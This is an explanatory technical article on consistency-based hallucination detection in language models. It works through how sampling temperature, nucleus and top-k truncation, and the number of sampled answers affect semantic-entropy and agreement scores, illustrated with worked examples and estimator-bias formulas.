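# Temperature, Decoding Settings and Sample Count in Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection

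## How disagreement among repeated answers is used to detect hallucinations

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Its answers to the same question can therefore differ in wording and sometimes in content. Consistency-based hallucination detection flags an answer as a likely hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, when repeated answers to the same prompt disagree. The method needs no reference database and, in its simplest form, uses only the model's text output, so it also works on commercial systems that don't expose their internals.

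The method assumes that false answers vary when a question is repeated. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Repeating the question exposes errors of this kind, but it does not expose an error that the model reproduces every time, such as a common misconception in its training data, however many answers are drawn.

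### The procedure

1. Generate the main answer, the one the user will see. This usually happens at a low temperature (a setting for randomness, defined below), so that the answer stays close to what the model finds most probable.
2. Draw N sampled answers from the same model on the same prompt, with more randomness.
3. Compare the answers by meaning, ignoring differences of wording.
4. Turn the comparison into a single number, the uncertainty score.
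5. Set a threshold. When the score exceeds it, the system can withhold the answer, warn the user or look the matter up.

In an invented example for the sotorasib question with N = 5, the main answer is "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" and the five sampled answers are "KRAS G12C", "The drug inhibits KRAS G12C", "KRAS G12D", "Its target is the G12C mutant of KRAS" and "EGFR". These are five different strings with only three meanings: G12C (three answers), G12D (one) and EGFR (one). Four of the five disagree with the main answer, so most detectors would flag it.

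Comparing the meanings of answers is an error-prone step. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question, which they check with a small language model trained on entailment. Equivalent answers form a meaning cluster. The classifier was right on 92.7% of 300 hand-labelled examples from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Its mistakes directly affect the score. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the clustering step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so a model that had the date right was scored as uncertain.

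A stricter threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, ran the language model LLaMA on TriviaQA, where about 62% of its answers were correct. When they kept only the half of the answers with the best scores, accuracy rose to around 90%, but the discarded half also contained many correct answers.

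### Two families of scores

One family measures agreement with the main answer. The standard example is SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SELFCHECKGPT*, built to check passages sentence by sentence. In its prompt-based variant a language model judges whether each sampled passage supports sentence i of the main answer, and the score is the average verdict:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

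Here xᵢₙ is 0 if sample n supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the judging model returns neither yes nor no. Another variant replaces the verdict with an entailment classifier's probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. A score near 0 suggests that the sentence is grounded, and a score near 1 suggests that it is hallucinated. The sotorasib answer scores 4/5 = 0.8. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, still scores a target response against N sampled generations.

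The other family ignores the main answer and measures how widely the sampled answers spread over meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in *Nature* the following year. Write P(c|x) for the total probability of all token sequences that answer question x with meaning c. Then

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c|x) log P(c|x)

Pooling answers by meaning can greatly change the measured entropy. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings. The lower figure describes the model's uncertainty much better, since 90% of the probability is on Paris.

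Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice the sum runs over the clusters that turn up in the sample. If token probabilities are available, they supply the weights. If not, Farquhar and colleagues simply count. With n_k of the N sampled answers in cluster k, discrete semantic entropy is

DSE(x) = −Σ_k (n_k/N) log(n_k/N)

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator because it uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. With few answers, its estimates are too low on average. For the sotorasib question, the frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 0.95 using natural logarithms. Five answers with five different meanings would give the maximum, log 5 ≈ 1.61. If all five answers share one meaning, the entropy is zero and the question is called a single-cluster question. Discrete semantic entropy cannot rank single-cluster questions against each other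 because they all score zero.

The two families can give different results on the same samples. If the main answer had been KRAS G12C, the disagreement score would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, while the entropy would have stayed at 0.95. Lin and colleagues describe this as the difference between uncertainty, a property of the question, and confidence, a property of one particular answer. They argue that confidence is the better guide to whether a given answer is correct, but their results support this only in part. On TriviaQA with 20 samples, moving from a question-level to an answer-level score raised detection AUROC (defined below) from 0.865 to 0.946 for LLaMA. For the newer LLaMA 2, both scores were about 0.89, and for gpt-3.5-turbo the answer-level score was slightly worse (0.805 against 0.818). A plausible reason is that the answers being judged were themselves random samples, so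 an answer-level score helps identify the outliers when the samples vary a lot but adds little when they nearly all agree.

### Temperature, nucleus sampling and top-k

At each step the model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T divides them beforehand:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

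Suppose three candidate tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature sharpens the distribution to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that T → 0 puts all the probability on the top-scoring token, while T → ∞ makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. According to the same paper, inference software such as vLLM and the OpenAI API typically returns log-probabilities computed at T = 1, regardless of the sampling temperature. Semantic entropy weighted with those values mixes two distributions, whereas the discrete version follows the sampling temperature because it only counts the sampled answers.

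Two further settings cut off the tail of the distribution. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 in the example at T = 1, the top two tokens add up to 0.91, so the sampler drops the third and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Setting p = 1 turns nucleus sampling off. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, regardless of how the probability is distributed.

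### How researchers grade a detector

Detection methods are usually compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. (Kuhn and colleagues swap "correct" and "incorrect" in their definition of AUROC, but their results follow the normal convention.) Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

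AUROC needs no threshold because it uses only the order of the scores and the labels marking each answer as right or wrong. How answers are labelled will matter when considering temperature. Manakul and colleagues instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of errors in the data. Because 73% of the sentences in their test set were inaccurate, a random detector scores 72.96 out of 100, so their figures cannot be compared directly with AUROC.

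### Two temperatures

The main answer should be as good as the model can make it, which favors a low temperature. The sampled answers, however, need some randomness to reveal any alternatives. Lin and colleagues note that all methods of this type degenerate at a temperature of zero, because every draw is the same and agreement between them is uninformative.

The temperature used to assess uncertainty can differ from the one used to produce the final output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), which deals with models that also take images and audio, says that one can sample at a higher temperature for the assessment and still produce the output at a low one. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) draws samples at several temperatures and suggests that the high-temperature samples could be used only to judge the low-temperature ones.

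In the main tests by Lin and colleagues, the 20 sampled answers are also the answers being judged. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, as they do in an appendix, therefore makes the samples less varied, which weakens the signal, and also changes which answers are judged and counted as wrong. A lower AUROC could then mean either that the detector got worse or that the remaining errors are ones no sampling would expose, and readers cannot tell which from the figures alone. A cleaner design would keep the judged answers fixed, grade them once, and vary only the sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues come close to this, since they grade an answer from a separate beam search (a procedure that tracks several promising partial answers and returns the most probable), although they give no temperature for that search.

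### Customary settings

The best-known papers chose their settings as follows. A dash marks a value that the paper's description of its main set-up does not give.

| Paper | Answer temperature | Sampling temperature | Top-p | Top-k | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | – (beam search, 5 beams) | 0.5 | – | – | 10 |
| Manakul and colleagues | 0.0 (beam search) | 1.0 | – | – | 20 |
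| Lin and colleagues | same as sampling | 1.0 (LLaMA 2: 0.6) | 1.0 (LLaMA 2: 0.9) | – | 20 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 50 | 10 |

A setting marked with a dash may still have been active, because generation software applies its own defaults. Lin and colleagues say they used the default configurations, which is why the settings for LLaMA 2 differ from those for the other models in their row. The row for Farquhar and colleagues covers their question-answering tests. For biographies written by GPT-4, they split each text into factual claims, generated six questions per claim, and drew only three new answers to each question. They then added the original claim to the set before computing the entropy, so the score includes the main answer, which it otherwise leaves out.

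In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues found T = 0.5 best and wrote that temperature and sampling method can have a significant effect. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues, a team that included Kuhn and both coauthors, sampled at T = 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, says the later work used newer models, longer answers and a different formula for combining the probabilities. It also mentions subtle bugs in the earlier code that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. So both statements may be true of the systems they describe, and the 2023 optimum deserves some caution.

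According to the same post, "5 or so is plenty" for the number of samples. That is half of what each Oxford paper used for question answering and a quarter of what SelfCheckGPT used. Using fewer samples can save significant money, since the group estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer.

Evidence about these choices comes from probability theory, which predicts how temperature, truncation and sample size should affect the scores; from experiments that vary one setting at a time; and from observations of current models, in some of which users can no longer set the temperature.

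## What probability theory predicts for temperature and truncation

Dividing a model's token scores by T has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. With pᵢ for the probability of token i at T = 1,

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the two forms are equivalent, so anyone who knows the probabilities at T = 1 can calculate the effect of any other temperature by hand.

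### The two extremes

Let p₁ be the probability of the most probable token at T = 1, and pᵢ that of any less probable token. At temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is (pᵢ/p₁)^(1/T). Because pᵢ/p₁ is below 1, this ratio falls to 0 as T approaches 0. Tokens tied for first place continue to share the probability, but if there is no tie, the entropy falls to 0, whether the most probable token reflects knowledge or a guess.

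As T grows, the ratio approaches 1, so all tokens become equally likely and the entropy per token approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* reports a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens for the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which puts this limit at 11.8 nats (units of entropy under natural logarithms). Answers sampled at the limit are gibberish, and ten of them would presumably form ten clusters, giving a discrete semantic entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30 on every question.

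So at both extremes all questions get the same score, and AUROC is 0.5. Between the extremes, Mattei and Loureiro prove that the entropy of a single token never falls as T rises. Written in terms of T, their result is

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

where Var(z) is the variance of the token scores under the tempered distribution, which cannot be negative. With the same set of possible answers, known and guessed questions therefore start from the same floor and end at the same ceiling. A detector can tell them apart only at temperatures where the entropy of the guesses has already risen and that of the known answers has not.

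### A known answer and a guess

This example uses two invented questions, each with three possible one-token answers that differ in meaning. On question A, the model strongly favors the correct answer, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 at T = 1. On question B, it is guessing, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so A's values become 0.81, 0.0036 and 0.0016, which rescale to 0.994, 0.004 and 0.002. B's rescaled values are 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following entropies in nats.

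| T | Question A | Question B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.25 |

The maximum entropy for three answers is log 3 ≈ 1.10. B's entropy is already close to that at T = 0.5, so raising the temperature further mostly increases A's entropy. The gap between them is largest near T = 0.5 (a finer grid puts the peak at about T = 0.45, but the curve is almost flat there).

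The gaps between the token scores determine where the peak occurs. The model starts to sample an alternative regularly once T is comparable to the gap between that token's score and the leading score, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In B the two alternatives score 0.13 and 0.47 below the leader, and in A they score 2.71 and 3.11 below it. At a temperature between those two ranges, the model regularly samples B's alternatives but rarely samples A's.

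This also means that the best temperature depends entirely on the distributions chosen. Two other invented pairs put it in quite different places:

| Known answer | Guess | Gap at T = 0.5 | Gap at T = 1 | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.69 | about 0.45 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.28 | about 0.3 |
| 0.99, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.87 | about 1 |

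Theory predicts that detection works best at an intermediate temperature, but it can't supply a default value for all models. The best temperature is lower for a model that gives less probability to the answers it has learned, and higher for a model that gives those answers high probability and favours one option even when it guesses.

The temperature at which the gap between A and B peaks also depends on the score. Suppose the main answer is the most probable one and the detector uses the share of sampled answers that disagree with it. On average this share is 1 minus the top probability, so at T = 1 it is 0.10 for A and 0.60 for B. The gap peaks at about T = 0.65, somewhat higher than for entropy.

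The size of the entropy gap between A and B matters, even though AUROC depends only on order and the exact entropies put B above A at every temperature in the table. A detector has to estimate entropy from a handful of answers, so sampling error can hide a small gap. At T = 0.1, ten answers to question B all agree about 9% of the time, and B then looks exactly as safe as A. A wide gap makes this kind of error less likely to affect the ranking.

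### What truncation removes

Temperature changes probabilities smoothly, whereas nucleus sampling sets some of them to zero. The result depends on the order of the two operations, and vLLM applies temperature before truncating.

With top-p = 0.9 and T = 1, the most likely answer to question A reaches the threshold on its own, so the sampler drops the other two and A's entropy falls from 0.39 to 0. B's two most likely answers have a combined probability of only 0.75, so the sampler keeps all three and the entropy stays at 1.08. Truncation therefore widens the gap from 0.69 to 1.08, which is larger than the gap at any temperature without truncation. Part of this increase comes from the numbers chosen for the example, which put A's top answer exactly at the threshold. If that answer had a probability of 0.89 and the next had 0.07, the sampler would keep both, and A's entropy would be 0.26.

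The same truncation also removes disagreement that could reveal an error. Suppose that the model's most probable answer to a third question is wrong and has a probability of 0.92, with 0.05 and 0.03 on two alternatives. Without truncation, ten sampled answers include at least one of the alternatives about 57% of the time. Top-p = 0.9 keeps only the wrong answer, so the alternatives never appear, however many samples are drawn.

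Entropy is misleading for this question even without truncation. The question's entropy is 0.33 at T = 1, and it is lower than that of question A, which the model got right, at T = 0.5, 1 and 2. Changing the temperature cannot fix this because the options within one token keep the same ranking at every T.

The arithmetic doesn't show whether real models' wrong answers look like question B or like this one. That depends on what a model learned in training and can only be found by measurement. At least some wrong answers are of the second kind, since *HACK* (2025) reports high-certainty hallucinations on Mistral models at T = 1, and more of them at T = 0.5.

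The effects of temperature and top-p depend on each other. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 lowers the wrong favourite's probability from 0.92 to just under 0.90, which brings the second answer back into the nucleus at top-p = 0.9. At very high temperatures, top-p hardly truncates at all: if all 131,072 tokens are equally likely, top-p = 0.9 keeps about 118,000 of them. Top-k sampling is a firmer safeguard there, since top-k = 50 keeps 50 tokens at any temperature and caps the entropy per token at log 50 ≈ 3.9. At T = 1, however, top-k = 50 would leave questions A and B unchanged because each has only three options.

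### Why tempering each token differs from tempering the whole answer

Most answers are longer than one token, and samplers apply temperature one token at a time. They temper the distribution for the next token, draw a token, and repeat. A temperature of T therefore raises the probabilities of single tokens to the power 1/T, but generally not the probabilities of complete answers.

In an invented example, a model asked for the author of a book answers "Anna Berg" with probability 0.40, "John Hill" with 0.30 and "John Reed" with 0.30, and each first name and surname is one token. Tempering whole answers at T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises Anna Berg to 0.47 and lowers each John to 0.26. Tempering token by token applies the same step to the first names, which changes Anna from 0.40 to 0.31 and John from 0.60 to 0.69. John's share then splits evenly between the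 two surnames. Anna Berg is the most probable answer, but token-by-token tempering makes it less frequent at T = 0.5, and at T = 0 the model would never produce it. A main answer generated at low temperature is therefore not always the model's most probable answer.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, compare the weights that token-level and answer-level tempering give to a candidate token, and prove that the two methods differ in general. Token-level tempering adds up the probabilities of all the answers that continue from the token, then raises the sum to the power 1/T. Answer-level tempering raises each answer's probability to that power before adding. For T below 1, the token-level method favours tokens with many moderately likely continuations, and the answer-level method favours tokens with a few very likely ones. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*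 (2026) gives a short proof that the difference comes from rescaling. Token-level tempering rescales at every step by a factor that depends on the words already written, while answer-level tempering uses one factor for all answers.

How much this matters for detection depends on whether the continuations mean the same thing. If the two strings that began with "John" had been spellings of one person's name, that person would already have held 0.60 of the probability, and token-level tempering would have correctly favoured that person. Because the strings name different people, tempering inflated the probability of a first name that two competing answers share.

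The calculation for questions A and B is unaffected because their answers are one token long, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two kinds of tempering are equivalent on the final token. The calculation should also hold approximately for a longer answer if the model is uncertain at only one point. For example, in "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C", the model may be nearly certain of everything except the last letter, which then behaves like a one-token answer.

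In other cases, entropy can even fall as temperature rises. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which the first token is 0 or 1 with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. After a 0 the second token is almost certain, and after a 1 it is close to a coin toss. Lowering the temperature makes 1 more likely as the first token, and so makes the uncertain continuation more likely. The entropy of the whole sequence rises from about 1.05 nats at T = 0.5 to about 1.08 at T = 0.1. The effect is small, and they leave open whether it matters in practice for real language models.

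Detectors can't use exact answer-level tempering instead, because the rescaling factor is a sum over every possible answer. Approximate methods exist, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that they fail to reproduce the intended distribution under realistic computing budgets. Detectors therefore have to use token-level temperature, and a given T can have different effects on short and long answers.

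### How errors build up in long answers

High temperatures do more damage to long answers than to short ones, for two reasons. The first is that a longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If each token independently has probability ε of making no sense in its place, an answer of n tokens contains no such token with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A toy model by Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, shows how abruptly ε can grow. It has 10 proper tokens with scores around 0 and 30,000 improper ones with a score of −10. Leaving out the small random spread that they add to the proper scores, the chance of an improper token is

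ε(T) = 30,000·e^(−10/T) / (10 + 30,000·e^(−10/T))

This comes to 0.0006% at T = 0.5, 0.19% at T = 0.7 and 12% at T = 1. Each improper token is very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability rises quickly with temperature. For a 50-token answer, the chance of at least one improper token is 0.03% at T = 0.5, 9% at T = 0.7 and over 99% at T = 1. The parameters are illustrative, and actual models are usually coherent at T = 1, so the sudden onset is more informative than the temperature at which it occurs.

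The other reason is that one error makes another more likely, because a language model continues from the text it has already produced, including its mistakes. In the toy model, an improper token raises the chance of another from p to 1 − (1 − p)², so a 12% chance becomes 23% after one improper token and 40% after two in a row. A proper token lowers the chance again, but never below its starting value.

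Du and colleagues support this account with a measurement on real language models. As they raised the temperature, the average entropy per token grew slowly and then rose sharply. When they forced the model to follow the text it would have written at T = 0, the entropy stayed low at the same high temperatures. Most of the jump must therefore come from the model continuing text that has already gone wrong, not from the flattened probabilities themselves. They wanted to choose temperatures for majority voting and similar methods, but the mechanism applies equally to sampled answers in a detector.

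This kind of variation is noise for detection. A long answer to a question that the model knows well can derail as easily as a guess, which raises its entropy for reasons unrelated to the question. The entropy gap between known and guessed questions should therefore close at a lower temperature for paragraphs than for one-word answers. Truncation helps keep long answers readable. In the toy model at T = 0.9, improper tokens hold about 4% of the probability, and top-p = 0.9 removes all of them. The same cut also hides a model's remaining doubt in short answers.

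### When the reported probabilities belong to another temperature

For the probability-weighted form of semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues require that the answers come from the same distribution p(s|x) that supplies the weights. Interfaces that report log-probabilities at T = 1 break this condition whenever the sampling temperature is not 1. vLLM's *v1 guide* describes a setting, logprobs-mode, that returns the processed values instead. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, the previous version, V0, took its log-probabilities after temperature scaling. Somebody who repeats a V0 experiment on V1 can therefore get different entropies without changing any setting.

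The consequences depend on the formula. The simplest way to estimate an entropy from samples is to average −log p over the answers drawn. If the answers come from temperature T and the log-probabilities from T = 1, the average approaches

Σᵢ pᵢ(T) · (−log pᵢ(1))

which is neither the entropy at T nor the entropy at T = 1. For questions A and B it gives 0.12 and 1.05 at T = 0.5, close enough to the correct 0.04 and 1.03. At T = 2 it gives 1.03 and 1.10, which leaves almost no gap. At T = 3 the values are 1.36 and 1.10, so the question that the model knows now looks more uncertain than the guess. High temperatures often draw A's unlikely alternatives, and each one enters the average with the large −log p that it had at T = 1.

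At low temperatures the mismatch can even help. As T approaches 0, every draw becomes the same and the true entropy falls to 0, but this average becomes the −log p of the most probable answer, 0.11 for A and 0.92 for B. The detector then measures the model's confidence in one answer instead of disagreement among answers. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* treats the separation as an advantage for its own method, which scores a single answer and so remains well defined at low sampling temperatures.

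Another approach adds up the reported probabilities within each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1 across the clusters found. Temperature then affects only which clusters are found. Once all three answers to question B have appeared, the score is 1.08 regardless of T.

The formula Kuhn and colleagues print is more sensitive. Taken literally, it averages −log P over the clusters found and counts each cluster once, however rare it is. When the samples include all three answers, question A scores 2.05 and question B only 1.12, which is again the wrong order. This can happen at T = 1 too, but it is more common at higher temperatures because A's rare answers are sampled more often. This may partly explain why their 2023 experiments favoured T = 0.5, although their paper does not test it.

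Discrete semantic entropy avoids the mismatch, but its score depends only on how many answers fall into each cluster, and with five or ten answers those counts are coarse.

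## What statistics predicts for small sets of answers

The detectors described so far draw between three and twenty answers per question. Even at an ideal temperature, so few draws give only a rough estimate of how much a model's answers disagree. Probability theory predicts both how rough this estimate is and some errors that always go in the same direction. The predictions here assume independent draws and, unless stated otherwise, error-free clustering.

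### How precisely a few answers measure agreement

Let p be the probability that a sampled answer means the same as the main answer. The share of N sampled answers that agree with the main answer is then p on average, with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

When p = 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is 0.20 at N = 5, 0.14 at N = 10 and 0.10 at N = 20. Halving the error always takes four times as many answers. With five answers, a main answer with p = 0.7 fails to get a majority about 16% of the time. With ten answers, fewer than half match it about 5% of the time.

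*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) models repeated yes-or-no calls to a language model in this way and notes that the variance is at most 1/(4N), reached at p = 0.5. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), a study of the values language models express in their choices, uses the same formula to decide how many questions to ask. Estimating a proportion to within 0.15 at 95% confidence takes about 43 observations in the worst case, at least twice as many as the usual detectors draw.

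The formula fails if the calls are correlated, which Nowak says shared randomness or caching could cause. In the standard correction, a correlation of ρ between any two answers multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. Ten answers with ρ = 0.1 therefore give only about as much precision as five independent ones. If a cache returns the same stored answer every time, the extra calls add no information.

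Small samples often show no disagreement at all. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.8, all the answers agree in about 33% of sets of five (0.8⁵) and 11% of sets of ten (0.8¹⁰). The question is then counted as having a single cluster, although on average one answer in five would be different. Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, since five answers would still all agree 5% of the time if the leading answer had a probability of only 0.55. The leading answer would need a probability of 0.74 for ten answers to all agree 5% of the time, and 0.86 for twenty.

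A detector that uses the share of the most common answer, with no separate main answer, has the additional problem that this share is too high on average, because chance helps determine which answer is most common. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove this in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*. For four possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the excess is 0.17 with two draws and 0.04 with eight. Agreement with a separately generated main answer doesn't have this bias, since the sampled answers play no part in choosing what they are compared with.

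### Why extra answers help less and less

A detector doesn't need an exact estimate of p, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the answers. Suppose a main answer recurs in each sampled answer with probability 0.9 if it is correct and 0.6 if it is wrong. The detector counts the recurrences and ranks main answers with more of them as more certain.

With N = 1 there are three possible outcomes:

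- The correct answer recurs and the wrong one does not, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The ranking is right.
- Both recur or neither does, with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. This is a tie and counts as half.
- Only the wrong answer recurs, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The ranking is reversed.

The AUROC is therefore 0.36 + 0.58/2 = 0.65. The same calculation with binomial counts gives the values for larger N.

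| N | AUROC | Tied pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.794 | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.865 | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.945 | 6% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.989 | 1% | 0.6% |

The first four extra answers add about 0.215 to the AUROC, the next five add 0.08 and the next ten add 0.04. Up to N = 5, nearly all the gain comes from breaking ties, since reversals are about as common at N = 5 as at N = 1. Beyond N = 5, the gain also comes from reducing noise. The true difference in agreement stays at 0.3, while the standard error of the observed difference, √(0.33/N), falls from 0.26 at N = 5 to 0.13 at N = 20. Once the standard error is well below the true difference, few mistakes remain for more answers to correct.

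In this example AUROC approaches 1 because every correct answer is more stable than every wrong one. On real questions, some wrong answers are more stable than some correct ones. Khanbayov and Kurban show that, with unlimited draws, the AUROC of the top answer's share equals the chance that a question with a correct top answer has a more concentrated answer distribution than one with a wrong top answer, with ties again counting as half. AUROC may exceed this limit at some sample counts, but it converges to the limit as the number of samples grows.

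AUROC can also rise above its limit before falling back towards it. Suppose that a fifth of the wrong answers in the example are stubborn and recur with probability 0.95, while the other wrong answers still recur with probability 0.6. The limit is then 0.80, because with enough samples the detector ranks every stubborn error as safer than every correct answer. AUROC is 0.77 at N = 5, 0.83 at N = 10 and 0.85 at N = 20, then falls to about 0.82 at N = 100. With few samples, the detector sometimes ranks a stubborn error as riskier than a correct answer by chance, but this becomes rarer as N grows. AUROC can therefore level off or fall even when nothing is wrong with the sampling.

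Stubborn errors occur in practice. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of a frontier model's samples agreed on a question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Khanbayov and Kurban measured how widely wrong answers varied when three open vision-language models read charts, but they changed the chart's drawing style instead of the sampling. When the most common answer was wrong, the errors were typically so concentrated that only agreement above roughly 0.67 to 0.75 would have ruled out a wrong majority. With ten answers, the standard error at that level is about 0.14, so an observed share of 0.8 gives little assurance that the true share is above the cutoff.

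### Why small samples underestimate entropy

Entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average, even though the frequencies themselves are correct on average. If the answers to a question have two equally likely meanings, the true entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Two sampled answers agree half of the time, giving an entropy of 0, and differ half of the time, giving 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value, because no pair of answers can give an entropy above 0.69 to offset the zeros.

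Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that plug-in entropy is never too high on average, and derive the approximate size of the error. Let K be the number of possible meanings, pₖ the true probability of meaning k, and p̂ₖ its observed share. The plug-in entropy can be split into two parts:

−Σₖ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ = −Σₖ p̂ₖ log pₖ − Σₖ p̂ₖ log(p̂ₖ/pₖ)

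The first part equals the true entropy on average, because each p̂ₖ equals pₖ on average. The sum subtracted from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observed shares are from the true ones, which is never negative. It is approximately Σₖ (p̂ₖ − pₖ)²/(2pₖ). The average of (p̂ₖ − pₖ)² is the squared standard error, pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N, so each meaning contributes (1 − pₖ)/(2N). Adding these up over all K meanings gives

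bias ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N)

The bias grows with the number of possible meanings and shrinks as more answers are sampled. For questions A and B from the previous section, which each have three possible answers, the formula predicts a bias of −0.10 at N = 10. The exact values are −0.10 for A and −0.11 for B. At N = 5, the formula predicts −0.20 for both, while the exact values are −0.16 for A and −0.24 for B.

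The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2N) back to the plug-in entropy. Nobody knows K for a language model's answers, so the usual substitute is k, the number of clusters observed, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes. If ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the plug-in entropy is 1.09 nats. With k = 4, the correction is 3/20 = 0.15, which raises the estimate to 1.24. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) explains that a more exact correction would need the unknown probabilities.

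This correction is usually too small because k leaves out the meanings that did not turn up. It is zero when all the answers fall into one cluster (k − 1 = 0), even though that apparent certainty may be an accident of sampling. Unseen meanings are common at ordinary sample sizes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common one, the third is a third as likely as the most common one, and so on. Under this assumption, ten answers should miss at least one meaning on average when more than four are possible.

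When K is larger than N, a sample is certain to miss some meanings, and the approximation breaks down. It can predict an underestimate larger than the true entropy, which is impossible because the score cannot go below zero. Coverage-based corrections estimate the probability of unseen meanings, but in the simulations in *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), the estimators with the least bias in this range tended to vary the most from sample to sample. McCabe and Huang also point out that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general.

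The sample size also limits the score to a maximum of ln N (the natural logarithm of N), which it reaches when every answer has a different meaning. This maximum rises from 1.61 for five answers to 3.00 for twenty. A question with fifty equally likely meanings has a true entropy of 3.91, which is above the maximum even for twenty answers. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides semantic entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The division doesn't change the ranking at a fixed N, and it doesn't make thresholds comparable between sample sizes. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings score 0.30 after the division, while twenty answers split evenly score 0.23.

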